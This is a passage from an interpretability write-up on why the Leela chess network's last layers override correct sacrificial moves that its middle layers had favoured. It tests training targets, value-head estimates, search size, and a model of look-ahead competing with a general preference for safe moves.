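Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how Leela implements its preference for safety. The Stockfish terms are stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and they measure only the position one move later. The researchers intervened on only one network, so the cause could be specific to chess or to networks that rescale their activations as Leela does. They do point to similar reports about language models, in which a correct answer is readable in the middle layers but the late layers override it.

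### Did the training ask for the safe move?

Leela's policy head learns to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. In training games, its target for each move is the share of visits that the search program gave that move. If the search gave more visits to the safe moves, the forgotten puzzles would come from the training target.

Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle with the original settings. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the probabilities after layer 13 were closer to this target than Leela's final probabilities were. Training would therefore have penalised the override if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did.

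When the value head evaluates the position after each move, it favours the right move over Leela's choice in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. Before either move, however, its average estimate is only a 21.6% chance of winning, with a 42.1% chance of a draw and a 36.3% chance of a loss. After the right move, the estimated chance of winning is 75.6%.

The first of these estimates is close to a weighted average of the estimates after each legal move,

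V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) V(position after m),

where V is the chance of winning and π(m) is the probability that Leela gives to move m. The right side comes to 23.0%, of which the right move contributes 12.8 points. A network that rated the position by its best line would give a figure much nearer to 75.6%. The match does not show that Leela calculates this average, but it gives no sign that the value head takes account of the best move's outcome in full.

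The complete engine does take account of it through its search program. The table shows how often the engine plays the right move in the forgotten puzzles as the search grows. In the second row, the engine uses the move probabilities read after layer 13 instead of the final ones.

| Size of search, in positions | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
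| After layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

A low probability makes the program examine a move later, but once it does, the value head's estimate makes it return to that line.

### Comparison or competition?

Leela may override the sacrifice because it looks ahead from both the sacrifice and the safe move and wrongly rates the safe move higher. But the experiments on forgotten puzzles examined only the winning line, and nobody has tested whether Leela represents anything that follows the safe move.

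The value head's estimates are evidence against Leela making a *sound* comparison of the two outcomes, since a network that chose by those estimates would nearly always play the right move. But the estimates come from separate runs, and within a single run Leela might rate the two outcomes differently and get them wrong.

A competition between separate influences would explain the results more simply. Suppose a move's score is

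z(m) = L(m) + S(m),

where L is what look-ahead adds and S reflects how safe the move looks in general. With invented numbers, a sacrifice might have L = 3 and S = −2, for a score of 1, and a quiet retreat L = 0 and S = 1.5, for a score of 1.5. The retreat wins. Halving S for every move gives the sacrifice 2 and the retreat 0.75, so the sacrifice wins, as it often did under steering. Removing L drops the sacrifice to −2, much as removing the look-ahead link made the right move less probable. Nothing in this model follows the retreat to its outcome.

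The probabilities in the queen example also look like a general shift against risky moves. In the last layer, the correct queen capture, on f1, fell from 30.6% to 5.8%. Another queen capture with check, on g3, loses badly, and it fell from 11.0% to 0.2%. Both captures lost probability to quiet moves, but the correct one went from about 3 times as probable as the other to about 34 times. The last layer seems to have lowered the probability of risky moves in general, while look-ahead, or something else that distinguishes the two captures, still favoured the correct one. This is a single position, but the published probabilities would allow the same check on thousands.

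The right move loses its lead in the feed-forward step, which also fits this explanation. That step processes each square separately, so it can't compare information across squares. It could still use a comparison that earlier attention steps had made and copied to the move's square. Lin and colleagues found that a newer Leela network computes the scores of different moves largely separately, which makes such a comparison less likely but doesn't rule it out.

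The test suggested earlier for Cruz's puzzles, with the same control, would also work on forgotten puzzles in which the safe move has its own predictable continuation. If damaging the square of the third move in that continuation raised the sacrifice's score relative even to moves outside both lines, the sacrifice's score would depend on what follows the safe move. If the score rose only relative to the safe move, separate influences would be enough to explain the override.
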